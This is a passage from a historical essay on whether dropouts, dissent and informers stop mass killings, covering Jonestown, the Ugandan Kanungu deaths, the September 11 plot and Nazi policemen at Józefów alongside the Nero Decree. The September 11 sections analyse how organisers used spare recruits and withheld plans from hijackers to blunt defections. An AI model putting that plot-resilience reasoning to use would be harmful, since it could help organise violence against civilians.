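
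### The members who left with Ryan

Ryan reached Jonestown on 17 November with reporters and four of the Concerned Relatives. That evening he told about 900 residents that Jonestown was the best thing that had ever happened to some of them, and they stood and applauded for a long time. But one resident slipped an NBC reporter a note asking to get out, and another made the same request to an American diplomat.

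By the next afternoon, fifteen members had decided to leave. Larry Layton, Blakey's brother, joined them, pretending to defect. Another eleven had left through the jungle that morning without Jones's knowledge.

Only fifteen people out of a thousand chose to leave, but most of them belonged to the Parks and Bogue families, who had followed Jones since Indiana. Jim Bogue managed the farm, and the Parks family helped run the clinic. Jones begged Jerry Parks not to leave with the Temple's enemies and offered to pay the family's fares if they would wait a few days. When Parks refused, Jones said, "I have failed."

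Ryan assured Jones that his report would be mostly favourable. A resident then attacked Ryan with a knife. Ryan was unhurt, but the diplomat insisted that he leave with the others. At the airstrip, Layton began shooting inside one of the two planes while other Temple members fired on the party from a trailer. They wounded ten people and killed Ryan, three journalists and Patricia Parks, who had just left the settlement with her family.

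The departures probably affected the timing of the killing more than the idea of it. Moore (1985) argues in *The Last To Die* that Jones planned Ryan's death in advance. Berdes and colleagues found no hard evidence of a plot but thought there might have been a contingency plan to kill Ryan if the residents failed to deceive him. They estimated that the final gathering began at about 5 p.m., some twenty minutes before the shooting, so Jones did not wait to hear that Ryan was dead.

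Even so, a plan to kill does not prove that Jones would have carried it out without the departures. He had called off the threat of September 1977 once he got what he wanted, and he might have done the same if Ryan had gone home alone.

### Willing death, coercion and murder

Part of the final meeting survives on tape. According to the notes in *1978 11 18 Death Tape Q042 Transcript*, Jones paused the 44-minute recording at least 80 times and probably expected someone to find it. He therefore partly chose what to record, and resistance may well be missing from the tape.

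The version of the tape that Howard, Whicker and colleagues transcribed in *Q042 Transcript of November 18 Project* still contains a good deal of resistance. Christine Miller, a 60-year-old member, proposed an airlift to the Soviet Union, argued that the babies deserved to live, and said that too few people had left to justify killing everyone else. Jones let her speak, but the crowd shouted at her until she gave up. Wessinger writes that Miller chose to die with her community, but the tape shows only that she stopped arguing.

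Children scream through much of the rest of the recording, and one refuses. Jones scolds the adults for upsetting them. He also gives the adults false reasons to go through with it, telling them that soldiers will torture the children and that one of the Concerned Relatives is dead at the airstrip, though the man was unhurt.

Of the 909 people who died at Jonestown, 294 were children under nineteen. Their deaths were murder, because the youngest could not have understood what was happening and the older ones had no real choice. Some adults, though, seem to have died willingly. On the tape, several thank Jones, and one woman tells the others they should rejoice.

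We cannot know how many adults died willingly. Lane (1982), in *Q042 Transcript, Mark Lane*, describes scores of guards with guns and crossbows around the meeting, but Lane was the Temple's lawyer and was under guard elsewhere for part of it. Blakey's earlier description of the white nights makes Lane's account more believable. *Q 875 Makes Case for Murder*, which draws on the accounts of several survivors, concludes that the deaths were probably a planned mass murder in which some people took part willingly. That description fits the evidence better than "mass suicide" does. Even the willing adults had spent months rehearsing their deaths in a place where trying to escape could lead to hard labour, drugs or confinement in a box.

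The tape also gives some evidence of how the departures affected those who stayed. One older Black woman said that she used to feel as Miller did but had changed her mind that day, because most of the people who left were white. Jones had just told the crowd the same thing. Howard and colleagues count about as many Black members as white among those who left, but Jones didn't know about the group in the jungle, and she presumably didn't either.

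In the threshold example given earlier, each departure makes the next one easier. At Jonestown, however, visible departures made at least one doubter loyal again. She might have been encouraged to leave by other departures, but these were secret. The first two adults to take the poison were young mothers who each had a close relative among those who had fled through the jungle. Howard and colleagues suggest that despair or shame may have moved them, but this is a guess.

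### Fragile groups

Wessinger's explanation is that Peoples Temple was a *fragile millennial group*. Millennial groups expect an imminent, collective salvation, on earth or in heaven. Each has what Wessinger calls an ultimate concern, the goal that matters most to its members. A group is fragile when its members feel persecuted and believe they are failing to reach this goal, often because of problems their own leader created. They may then kill to protect the goal rather than give it up.

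At Jonestown the goal was the community's own solidarity, so every departure damaged it directly, and dying together would at least prevent more departures. By contrast, Wessinger classes the Branch Davidians, a Texas sect that federal agents besieged in 1993, as an *assaulted* group because the authorities attacked first. Their leader had prophesied a violent conflict with the government, so the siege strengthened their faith, and members who came out did not threaten the goal. Her third category is *revolutionary* groups, whose doctrine calls for violence against an enemy. Aum had such a doctrine, but she counts it as fragile because it killed to protect its endangered goal.

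The theory explains why a few departures could matter so much, but it is hard to test. Wessinger assigned the categories after the events, partly by asking who started the violence and why. A sense of persecution and failure is easy to find in a group that has already killed people. She also discusses Chen Tao, which shared many features with the violent groups but was not involved in violence when it drew wide attention in 1998.

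Other explanations emphasise outside pressure more. Wessinger summarises an argument by Moore, whose two sisters died at Jonestown, that the residents were caught in a "vise" of lawsuits, federal investigations, hostile press coverage and internal dissension, with nowhere left to go. Much of this pressure was real. Tim Stoen sued for more than $56 million, and for months in 1977 the US Postal Service sent back residents' Social Security cheques, worth about $37,000 a month. But Charles Garry, another of the Temple's lawyers, found no evidence of the government conspiracy that Jones described.

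Jones could not have organised so many deaths alone, though Berdes and colleagues mostly blame him and portray him as a paranoid master of "mind control". He was in decline, addicted to drugs, slurring his words over the loudspeakers and sometimes unable to walk unaided. Mary McCormick Maaga, whose research Wessinger uses, argues that his power had shrunk in Guyana and that the young women who ran the settlement were exhausted and had come to see collective death as a form of protest.

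Jones raised suicide in 1973 and rehearsed it in 1976, before the main campaign against the Temple began, which counts against outside pressure as the original cause. The later effects of outside pressure are hard to separate from those of the defections, because former members led the campaign and their departure had also weakened the Temple.

### A disputed case in Uganda

The Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, a sect that had broken away from the Catholic Church, may have followed a similar path. On 17 March 2000 several hundred members died in a fire at its headquarters in Kanungu. Mayer reports in *Apocalypse in Uganda* (2005) that investigators then exhumed 444 bodies at four other sites. According to the Uganda Human Rights Commission's *The Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God Indicted* (2002), they found 153 bodies at one site, including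 59 children, and 21 of the 153 had signs of strangulation. The commission concluded that the leaders had planned the fire, and noted that the sect had sold its cattle beforehand for a third of their value or less.

According to the usual explanation, members demanded their property back when the world did not end on 31 December 1999, and the leaders killed them to silence them. The evidence for this motive is thin. MSNBC's *Uganda sect members speak of doom* (2000) reports that it was only a common local belief until one former member supported it on 2 April, more than two weeks after the fire. The Christian Science Monitor's *Uganda seeks answers in wake of mass cult suicide* mentions a report that the sect's leader had moved the date to the end of 2000, which would have given disappointed members a reason to wait.

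Even the number of dead in Uganda is uncertain, with estimates from about 780 to about 1,000. Vokes (2013) still calls mass murder a "hypothesis" in *Epilogue*, the last chapter of a book based on eight years of research, and notes that nobody had been held accountable for the deaths. Discontent may have led to the killings, but the case adds little to the evidence from Jonestown.

### Whom defection protects

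Of the 26 people who left Jonestown on 18 November, 25 survived. Earlier defectors had exposed the Temple, and Blakey had described Jones's plan for mass death in detail six months before he carried it out.

Exposure probably made things worse for those who stayed. The formula for betrayal used earlier assumes that a project ends once someone believes a warning and acts on it. Ryan believed the former members, and his visit set off the killing. A larger or more careful intervention by the US government might have gone better, but Jones had threatened mass suicide over a custody case, so a raid could have had the same result. A warning is much harder to use when the plotters already control the intended victims.

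This danger is greatest for groups that kill their own members, as both of these mainly did. Their victims were already gathered in one place, and killing them took little skill. A group that wants to kill large numbers of strangers needs a working weapon first, so an early defection can stop it, as happened with R.I.S.E. Once the group can attack, exposure can endanger strangers too, as it did with Aum.

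## The September 11 plot: dissent and dropouts that did not stop it

Departures made much less difference to the September 11 plot than they did at Jonestown, where a few helped to set off the killing. At least four men Osama bin Laden had chosen for the plot backed out, and most of al-Qaeda's ruling council reportedly objected to it. But on 11 September 2001 nineteen other men hijacked four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people.

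Much of what we know about the plot's inner workings comes from captured members of al-Qaeda. The 9/11 Commission explains in *Al Qaeda Aims at the American Homeland* (2004), a chapter of its official report, that it could only read intelligence reports on their interrogations and could not question the prisoners or talk to the interrogators. The CIA had waterboarded the most important of these witnesses, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who devised and managed the plot.

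### The men who dropped out

Mohammed first proposed hijacking ten planes. Bin Laden approved a smaller version in early 1999 and gave him four men. Two were Yemenis, who had trouble getting US visas, so Mohammed planned a separate attack for them on flights in East Asia. Bin Laden cancelled the Asian attack in spring 2000 because it would be too hard to coordinate with the American one.

The other two, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, reached California in January 2000 but failed to learn English or how to fly. Mihdhar went home to Yemen without permission that June, after the birth of his first child, leaving Hazmi on his own. Mohammed wanted to drop Mihdhar from the plot, but bin Laden overruled him, and Mihdhar came back 13 months later to take part in the attack.

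By then al-Qaeda had found better pilots. Mohamed Atta, Marwan al-Shehhi and Ziad Jarrah had been students in Hamburg, spoke English and knew how to live in the West. Hani Hanjour, a Saudi, already had a commercial pilot's certificate when he arrived at a training camp in Afghanistan. Ramzi Binalshibh, another of the Hamburg students, applied for a US visa four times without success, so he coordinated the plot from abroad.

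The remaining recruits were the "muscle" hijackers, who would storm the cockpits and control the passengers. Mohammed said he had meant to use 25 or 26 hijackers in all. The 9/11 Commission's *Outline of the 9/11 Plot*, an earlier staff paper, names nine Saudis who were candidates at some point but did not take part, and a tenth man who may also have been a candidate.

| Why they did not take part | Candidates |
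|---|---|
| Took fright after airport security in Bahrain stopped and questioned one of them | Saeed al-Baluchi, Qutaybah al-Najdi |
| Had second thoughts, or their families intervened | Saud al-Rashid, Mushabib al-Hamlan |
| Withdrew while in Canada, possibly from a later attack | Abderraouf Jdey |
| Al-Qaeda's leaders removed them, one as too high-strung and the other to save him for a later operation | Zuhair al-Thubaiti, Ali al-Ghamdi |
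| Could not get a US visa or enter the country | Khalid al-Zahrani, Saeed al-Ghamdi, Mohamed al-Kahtani |

Only the first five lost their commitment or gave in to their families. Hamlan is the best documented of them, and the 9/11 Commission takes his story from a prisoner's interrogation. While still at school, he became involved with a group that watched jihad videos. He trained in Afghanistan and told bin Laden in person that he wanted to become a martyr. In October 2000 he went to Saudi Arabia with another recruit, Ahmed al-Nami, and both obtained US visas.

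Once he had the visa, Hamlan began to have doubts. He phoned home against orders, and his brother told him that their mother was ill. Nami reminded him of his oath, but Hamlan refused to go back to Afghanistan. He told his brothers that he had been fighting in Chechnya, removed the visa from his passport in case they asked to see it, and returned to college. Mohammed later sent Zahrani to change Hamlan's mind, but Zahrani failed. Nami later helped hijack one of the planes.

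Immigration officers may have damaged the plot more than any member's change of heart did. On 4 August 2001, Atta drove to Orlando airport to collect Kahtani, the last of the muscle hijackers. Officers turned Kahtani away because he had a one-way ticket and little money and couldn't explain what he planned to do in the country. The other three planes had five hijackers each, but Jarrah's had only four. Its passengers fought back, which a fifth hijacker might have made harder, and it was the only plane that didn't reach its target.

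### How spare recruits protect a plot

Mohammed denied that three men who got their visas late were replacements for dropouts. He said he wanted as many hijackers in the United States as possible, even six or seven to a plane. But extra recruits protect a plot against dropouts whether or not the organisers intend them as replacements.

Suppose an attack needs 19 people and each recruit has a one in five chance of quitting, regardless of what the others do. If the organisers recruit exactly 19, the chance that all of them stay is 1.4 percent. If they recruit 26, the chance that at least 19 stay is 87 percent.

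Extra recruits, however, make betrayal more likely. If each person has a 2 percent chance of informing, the chance that nobody does falls from 68 percent with 19 recruits to 59 percent with 26. All these percentages are illustrative. Al-Qaeda also didn't strictly need 19 hijackers, since it could have used smaller teams or fewer planes.

### Ziad Jarrah's last trip to Germany

Pilots were harder to replace than muscle hijackers, and in the summer of 2001 Jarrah seemed close to leaving. He came from a wealthy Lebanese family, had attended Christian schools, and had a reputation for knowing the best discos in Beirut. Although the other hijackers had cut off regular contact with their families, Jarrah phoned his girlfriend in Germany, Aysel Senguen, hundreds of times, and she once came to Florida and watched him train.

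Jarrah resented taking orders from Atta. Binalshibh thought their quarrel was partly about Jarrah's visits home and partly about Jarrah's isolation. Atta and Shehhi had gone to flight school together, but Binalshibh, who was supposed to train with Jarrah, could not get into the United States.

In mid-July, Mohammed and Binalshibh discussed the problem in code, calling Atta and Jarrah an unhappy couple. Mohammed warned that it would be expensive if Jarrah wanted a "divorce". He told Binalshibh to send funds to Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member who had been taking flying lessons in Oklahoma, and Binalshibh sent about $14,000.

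On 25 July, Jarrah flew to Germany on a one-way ticket that Senguen had bought him. He had always had a return ticket for his earlier trips to see her and his family. Binalshibh met him at the airport, and a few days later the two had an emotional conversation in which Binalshibh urged him to see the plan through. Jarrah was back in the United States on 5 August.

The evidence that Jarrah wavered is circumstantial. Binalshibh said Mohammed had worried for nothing. Mohammed denied that Moussaoui was ever a substitute and claimed to be saving him for a second wave of attacks, but he also said he had been too busy that summer to plan one. *The Attack Looms*, another chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, therefore treats Moussaoui as a possible replacement for Jarrah.

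If Zacarias Moussaoui was meant to be the spare pilot, he was a poor one. He had about 50 hours of flying time and had never flown solo. His request to learn to fly large jets made an instructor suspicious. The instructor reported him, and immigration officers arrested him on 16 August. The two other pilots whom Mohammed had recruited for the second wave had already backed out. Al-Qaeda therefore seems to have had no spare pilot ready in the last 26 days before the attack, and if Jarrah had left then, it would probably have had one fewer plane. The attack could still have gone ahead with the other three, which killed nearly all the victims.

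### What the hijackers knew

Bin Laden personally chose the muscle hijackers, and each swore an oath to carry out a suicide operation. According to Mohammed, they did not learn that the operation meant flying planes into buildings until they reached the United States. They learned the specific targets only in late August. Their trainer in Afghanistan also taught them about truck bombing and other methods, so that anyone caught could not reveal what kind of attack was coming.

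Most of these men arrived between late April and the end of June 2001. Atta and Shehhi looked after those who landed in Florida, and Hazmi and Hanjour took charge of the rest, several of whom shared a one-room apartment in New Jersey. Atta forbade them to contact their families, though some wanted to say goodbye. He did not choose a date until mid-August, and bin Laden had ordered him not to tell the others until the last minute. A hijacker horrified by the full plan would have had a few weeks at most to act on his doubts, while living with comrades who could watch him.

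These precautions limited what a dropout could reveal, but a dropout could still know enough to endanger the plot. Hamlan knew that bin Laden was planning an attack on the United States. He had met Mohammed, and in Jeddah he had briefly shared an apartment with Nami and Waleed al-Shehri, who both became hijackers. If he had told the Saudi police this in late 2000, the authorities might have stopped both men from entering the United States the following spring.

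### Objections from the leadership

By July 2001, word of a coming attack had spread through al-Qaeda, and its leaders were divided. Mullah Omar, whose Taliban government ruled most of Afghanistan and sheltered bin Laden, reportedly opposed attacking the United States. The Taliban hoped to defeat the rival Northern Alliance that year and had reason to fear that the Americans would join the war. But Mohammed said that Omar's objection was ideological, that he preferred attacks on Jews, and that he was also under pressure from Pakistan to keep al-Qaeda from operating abroad.

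Several of bin Laden's senior advisers sided with Omar. Sheikh Saeed al-Masri, who managed al-Qaeda's finances, thought the group should defer to its host, and by one account he also feared how the United States would respond. Abu Hafs the Mauritanian reportedly wrote to bin Laden with objections based on the Qur'an. Except perhaps for his, these objections were about strategy and authority, like many of the complaints that lead fighters to leave violent groups. They were not refusals to kill civilians.

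Bin Laden argued that an attack would support the Palestinian uprising, protest against American troops in Saudi Arabia, and bring in recruits and donations. He formally told the ruling council about the plan only in late August, when the planning was complete and all the hijackers were in the United States. Some members objected, and he replied that Omar had no authority to forbid jihad outside Afghanistan. Most of the council reportedly still disagreed, but he went ahead.

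Bin Laden could risk annoying Mullah Omar because the Taliban needed al-Qaeda. They were counting on its fighters for their offensive and on its assassins to kill the Northern Alliance's leader, Ahmed Shah Massoud, who died on 9 September. Slight evidence suggests that Omar had accepted the attack on the United States by then. The 9/11 Commission cautions that its account of these disputes is probably incomplete, because its sources did not know everything al-Qaeda and the Taliban were planning.

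Mohammed had more success in resisting bin Laden, because he controlled the preparations. He said bin Laden pressed him three times to attack early, and once told him that bringing the planes down would be enough, even if they hit no targets. Mohammed refused each time because the teams weren't ready. In Aum Shinrikyo, by contrast, senior men overruled subordinates who knew more about the weapons. Mohammed claimed never to have sworn allegiance to bin Laden, and his independence probably made the attack deadlier.

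### Quitting and informing

In the 9/11 Commission's account, none of the dropouts or dissenting leaders warned the United States. Their silence doesn't prove that they were unusually loyal. By the survival formula used earlier, if 29 people each had a 5 percent chance of informing in a year, there would be about a 23 percent chance that all of them kept quiet.

Some information did get out. In June 2001 a CIA source reported that Mohammed was preparing people to go to the United States, which was true but too general for the police to know whom to arrest. Moussaoui's arrest was a more serious threat to the plot. Binalshibh said that bin Laden and Mohammed might have called off the attack if they had known about the arrest, but they learned of it only after September 11. Moussaoui had been in touch with Binalshibh but apparently not with the hijackers, and investigators did not discover his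 link to Binalshibh in time.

A former al-Qaeda member who uses the name Aimen Dean did inform on the group. In his 2018 memoir, *Nine Lives*, he says that he swore allegiance to bin Laden in 1997, turned against al-Qaeda after it bombed two US embassies in East Africa in 1998, and spied on it for British intelligence until 2006. If this is true, his doubts led him to work against the group for years, which none of the September 11 dropouts is known to have done. But British intelligence does not normally confirm who has worked for it, so the public largely has to take his word for his motives, what he reported and which attacks he helped to prevent.

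Even by his own account, Dean was not part of the September 11 plot, and the attacks went ahead while he was informing. An informer can reveal only what he knows, and Mohammed said that only a handful of people in al-Qaeda knew the full plan.

A hijacker who quit removed only himself from the plot, and the organisers could replace him or manage with a smaller team. A member who turned informer could have identified the others and the people who sent them money, and spare recruits would have been no help if the police arrested them too. Betrayal therefore threatens a plot with spare members far more than resignation does, provided that the informer knows enough and the authorities act in time.

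An earlier plot ended when an accomplice turned in Ramzi Yousef, Mohammed's nephew and the organiser of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, who was planning to blow up cargo planes bound for the United States. Pakistani authorities arrested Yousef in Islamabad in February 1995. Mohammed had helped develop the plan but escaped arrest. In 1996 he met bin Laden in Afghanistan and proposed crashing planes into American buildings.

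## Nazi Germany: mass murder without uniform conviction, and the order to destroy Germany

Unlike al-Qaeda, the Nazis controlled a state, so a policeman or official with doubts had nobody in Germany to warn. He could refuse to take part, but his refusal mattered only if the regime could not manage without him.

From 1941 the Nazi regime ordered Germans to murder the Jews of Europe, and they and their helpers killed about six million. But when Adolf Hitler ordered them in March 1945 to destroy Germany's own factories, railways and utilities, they mostly did not do it.

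### The offer at Józefów

In 1942 the German authorities in occupied Poland wanted to empty the ghettos, but the war against the Soviet Union left them almost no soldiers to do it, so they relied heavily on the Order Police, Germany's ordinary uniformed police. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) reconstructs the day one of its units, Reserve Police Battalion 101, first had to kill. It draws on investigators' interrogations of 210 former members in the 1960s and early 1970s.

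The battalion had about 500 men. Most of the rank and file were working-class men from Hamburg whom the army thought too old for the front, and their average age was 39. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi party, but all had grown up before it came to power. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, was a 53-year-old career policeman whom his men called "Papa Trapp".

On 13 July 1942 they drove to Józefów, a village with about 1,800 Jewish inhabitants. They had orders to send the young men to a labour camp and shoot the other 1,500 or so, who were women, children and elderly people. Trapp had tears in his eyes as he explained this. He said he did not like the orders either, and that it might help the men to think of the bombs falling on women and children in Germany. Then he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it.

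One man stepped forward. When his captain began to berate him, Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others then stepped forward. Together they made up less than 3 percent of the battalion. A lieutenant had refused the day before, and Trapp had let him escort the labourers instead.

More men got out of the shooting once it was under way. Some asked a sergeant for a different job and went to guard the road. Others stayed around the trucks and tried to look busy. One man gave up after shooting an old woman, and another after finding that his second victim was a German mother from Kassel. Officers also excused some men who were deliberately shooting past their victims. But most of the shooters carried on until dusk, by which time about 1,500 people were dead.

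In an extract from his 1992 book *Ordinary Men*, Browning (2024) estimates that 10 to 20 percent of the battalion did not become killers. Even at the upper figure, about 400 men were left, more than enough to murder unarmed villagers. Military History Matters' *The ‘ordinary men’ who committed mass murder* puts the number of people the battalion murdered in Poland at 38,000. The battalion also forced many others onto trains to the Treblinka death camp.

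### What refusal cost

After the war, defendants regularly claimed that anyone who refused to kill would have gone to a concentration camp or died. Browning reports that in hundreds of trials over 45 years, no defendant or lawyer could document a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians led to such a punishment.

In Battalion 101 the consequences of refusing to kill were fairly mild. The lieutenant asked to go home to Hamburg, was allowed to in November 1942 and was later promoted. The first man to step forward at Józefów had to go on almost every operation against partisans, but he did not have to join the hunts for Jews in hiding. Another man who refused got extra guard duty and no promotion. In the worst case Browning found, a vengeful officer assigned a man to a firing squad because the man had not yet taken part in a shooting.

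The men seem to have feared their comrades' contempt more than punishment. The battalion was going to kill the Jews of Józefów whether or not any one man joined in, so anyone who stepped out was leaving a horrible job to the others. He also had nobody else to turn to for company in a hostile country. Most refusers therefore said they were too weak to shoot, which offended nobody and gave the men who did shoot no reason to think they were doing wrong.

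Careers also mattered. The lieutenant and another refuser said that they had businesses at home and did not need to get ahead in the police. One captain had stomach cramps, probably caused in part by the killings, and hid them from his superiors to keep his command. Alcohol made the killing easier to bear. There was vodka in the forest at Józefów, and one policeman who didn't drink said that most of the others drank so much because of the shootings.

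Browning compares the massacre with the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which a scientist told volunteers to give another person what they thought were increasingly severe electric shocks. About two-thirds continued to the most severe shock. But when fellow participants, who were really actors, refused to continue, 90 percent of the volunteers stopped too. Something similar may have begun at Józefów when Trapp protected the first man to drop out and others followed. As in the earlier threshold example, it went no further because too few of the remaining men were willing to leave when only a dozen had.

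### Willing executioners or ordinary men

The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen read the same interrogations and concluded that the men had killed because they wanted to. He and Browning debated this at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum in April 1996, and their talks appear in Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier (1996), *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate*. Both accepted that a great many ordinary Germans took part in the murders and had considerable freedom not to, but they disagreed about the motive.

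Goldhagen argued that most Germans held an "eliminationist" antisemitism, the belief that Jews were so evil and powerful that Germany had to get rid of them. He claimed that this belief was common well before 1933 and that the Nazi state only had to act on it. The killers thought the murders were just, so in his view conformity and ambition explained little. He stressed their enthusiasm. One member of Battalion 101 recalled that so many men volunteered for the firing squads that some had to stay behind. Men also ordered copies of photographs of the battalion's operations.

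His best evidence comes from the march from Helmbrechts in the last weeks of the war, one of the death marches on which guards drove prisoners away from the camps as the Allies approached. On the second day, an adjutant of SS head Heinrich Himmler ordered the guards to stop killing Jews and to treat their prisoners well. In three weeks of marching, the guards killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women and none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women who had set out with them. Obedience cannot explain killings that a superior had forbidden. Pressure from comrades may explain why a guard joined in, but it doesn't explain why the group singled out Jews.

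Browning replied by pointing to killers who had not grown up in Germany. Battalion 101 included 14 young men from Luxembourg, and a German witness remembered them being present at all of his company's operations against Jews except Józefów. Two of them later published accounts of their service that describe their acts of disobedience in detail but never mention Jews. Browning reasons that if they had refused to shoot, they would have taken credit for it. His argument is reasonable, but it depends on one witness and on what the two accounts leave out.

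He also pointed to victims who were not Jewish. In January 1943 some reserve policemen were about to go to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. They went to the village of Niezdów and found that nearly everyone but the elderly had fled. They shot the twelve to fifteen old people who remained, most of them women, burned down the village and returned to the cinema.

Browning also cites Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew who passed as a Pole and worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in what is now Belarus. Three of the post's thirteen policemen never went on expeditions against Jews, and nobody seemed to mind. The second in command was an enthusiastic killer. It seemed to Rufeisen that the policemen generally thought of killing Jews as dirty work, unlike fighting partisans, and preferred not to discuss it. He had no motive to excuse them,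 so his account is better evidence of reluctance than what the killers said in their own defence.

Part of the dispute is about such self-serving statements. Goldhagen rejected them unless other evidence confirmed them. This protects a historian from lies, but a man who hated what he was doing and hid it from his comrades may have no evidence except his own word. Browning was willing to use testimony that was unusually detailed and believable. One policeman told investigators that he remembered only a few minor deportations, but two days later he came back uninvited and described how he had deliberately missed his fourth victim at Józefów, run into the woods and vomited.

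Browning's account of a mixture of enthusiasts, refusers and a large group that went along seems to fit the evidence better than Goldhagen's view, though the Helmbrechts case shows that some guards needed no pressure. Under either view, there is little reason to hope that weak commitment will prevent mass murder. Murderous beliefs can be common enough to supply all the killers a state needs if Goldhagen is right, and a state can also use men who hold such beliefs weakly if Browning is.

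### How the killing survived reluctance

After Józefów the battalion seldom had to do everything itself. At the largest massacres other units supplied the shooters, while the policemen rounded up the victims and formed a cordon. More often they drove people from the ghettos onto trains, with the help of auxiliaries the SS had recruited from prisoner-of-war camps. Decades later the men still spoke with horror about Józefów, but they could describe the deportations with detachment. "I was only in the police cordon there" was a standard excuse. Similarly, nearly all of Milgram's volunteers obeyed when they had only a supporting task and someone else gave the shocks.

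Killing with gas took this separation further. The SS turned to it partly out of concern about the strain that shooting put on the killers. The death camps also needed very few Germans. In the camps of Operation Reinhard, the programme to murder the Jews of German-occupied Poland, auxiliaries outnumbered Germans by about four to one. Transport took few people too. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Order Police* describes a train that left Vienna for the Sobibor death camp in June 1942 with about 1,000 Jews and 16 policemen guarding them.

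The regime could therefore let individuals abstain and replace them, but it was much harsher towards anyone who might spread the refusal. According to Browning, men in the killing units who encouraged others not to shoot faced courts-martial for defeatism and undermining morale. A man who talked his company out of shooting might have stopped a massacre, at least for that day.

Doubts also had little time to grow. People who leave violent groups often take years to become disillusioned, but most of the killing in the Holocaust took less than a year. In mid-March 1942, 75 to 80 percent of the people who would die in it were still alive, and eleven months later about the same share were dead.

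In his 2004 book *Final Solutions*, the political scientist Benjamin Valentino argued from cases like this that leaders usually choose mass killing as a means to their own political or military ends, and that a fairly small number of armed men can carry it out if the victims are unarmed. The public does not have to hate the victims or approve of the killing, as long as it remains passive. If he is right, a shortage of believers protects potential victims only when it affects the leaders and the few units they need.

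Jonathan Leader Maynard objects in *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022) that this understates the role of ideology. He agrees that most participants are not true believers, but thinks ideology can still shape what they do. Some accept only the part of it that describes the victims as a threat. Others go along because they assume everyone around them accepts it, or use it to advance themselves. Ideology also influences whom the leaders regard as enemies.

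Browning's findings on police indoctrination fit this fairly well. The weekly circulars were dull and devoted little space to Jews, and two pamphlets on race ended with a call to have more children. None of the surviving material was written to prepare the men to kill women and children. Yet the men had learned from years of propaganda to think of Jews as enemies, so Trapp could mention Allied bombing as if it had something to do with the villagers of Józefów. That appeal could work even if few of the policemen had studied the doctrine or understood it.

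### The order to destroy Germany

By March 1945 American troops had crossed the Rhine and the German economy was close to collapse. On 19 March, Hitler ordered the destruction of everything in Germany that the enemy might use, including transport, communications, factories and supplies. The order, reproduced in Hitler and Speer (1945), *Hitler’s “Scorched Earth” Decree (Nero Decree)*, made the army responsible for destroying military and transport installations. The Gauleiters, the Nazi party's regional chiefs, had to destroy industry and supplies with the army's help.

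The order gives only military reasons, but Albert Speer, the armaments minister, had heard others. In a letter to Hitler on 29 March, he repeated what Hitler had told him the evening before the order. If the war was lost, Hitler had said, the nation was lost too, and there was no need to preserve even what people would require for a primitive existence. The best Germans were already dead, he had said, and the future belonged to the stronger nation in the east. Speer probably did not invent these remarks, since he was writing to the man who had supposedly made them, although he later had good reason to make Hitler look monstrous.

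Speer obstructed the order. According to The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall*, he persuaded Hitler by the end of March to give him sole authority to carry it out, even though Hitler realised that Speer would almost certainly delay it. The economic historian Adam Tooze writes in *The Wages of Destruction* that Speer's instructions allowed local authorities to disable factories and bridges without destroying them.

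What happened next depended on people in each district. In the Ruhr, Germany's great industrial region, the industrialists Albert Vögler and Walter Rohland argued with army commanders about one of the main bridges. They agreed to make it impassable but to leave the water, gas and power lines intact. American troops arrived before the argument ended.

These people wanted something left after the defeat. Firms and regions looked for ways to survive, and even in Berlin officials were planning for a future without Hitler. One tried to fill the city's granaries so that people could eat until the next harvest, and another worked out how to supply farm tools and clothing. The museum quotes the historian Ian Kershaw, who called the order's failure the first obvious sign that Hitler's authority was fading.

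### How Speer improved his story

After the war, Speer presented himself as having turned against Hitler for Germany's sake. He told the Nuremberg court in June 1946 that he had wanted to assassinate Hitler in February 1945 because Hitler meant to continue the war regardless of the consequences for the German people (Harvard Law School Library, 1946).

This is hard to reconcile with what Speer wrote in March 1945. In his letter of 29 March, he said he had believed in victory with all his heart until he saw the destruction order. He may have been flattering Hitler, but his memorandum of 18 March is even harder to explain away. *Drastic Measures to Defend the Reich at the Oder and the Rhine* (Schwendemann, 2003) examines this memorandum, which went largely unnoticed for decades.

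Tooze compares Speer's memorandum of 18 March 1945 with a better-known one from 15 March, in which Speer argued against destroying industry in the west because the population would need it. In the later memorandum, he urged Hitler to mass every available soldier along the rivers and defend the rest of Germany to the last man. He hoped that a few more weeks of resistance might win the enemy's respect and improve the outcome. About 1.4 million German soldiers died in the first five months of 1945.

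Speer was also less defiant than he later suggested. He objected to the order in writing but apparently not in person to Hitler, and he issued his detailed instructions only after their last business meeting. Roy (2016) argues that he later manipulated the story of his resistance to build an image as the "gentleman Nazi". This does not mean he carried out the order. But it also failed because of many local people, and because the Allied armies left only seven weeks in which to do any damage.

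### Why obedience broke in one case and held in the other

Certain defeat can't be the whole explanation, because prisoners kept dying at German hands until the end of the war. *Into Dust*, the London Review of Books' review of Kershaw's *The End*, reports that the camps held 715,000 people at the beginning of 1945 and that fewer than half were alive six months later. The guards from Helmbrechts were killing Jewish women in the same weeks that other Germans were trying to save bridges.

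| | Józefów, 1942 | Helmbrechts march, 1945 | Destruction order, 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Jews in occupied Poland | Jewish prisoners | Germans, including those who had to carry it out |
| Was defeat certain? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cost of refusing | Contempt, unpleasant duties, a slower career | Nothing official, since an order forbade the killing | Possibly death, but delay was easy to disguise |
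| Result | Most men took part | Guards killed 275 of 580 | Officials and industrialists left much intact |

The danger of refusing does not explain the difference either, because refusal was fairly safe at Józefów, where it was rare, and open refusal was far more dangerous in 1945. Military courts sentenced at least 30,000 German soldiers to death during the war for desertion, defeatism and similar offences, and the army shot about 20,000 of them, compared with 48 executed in the First World War.

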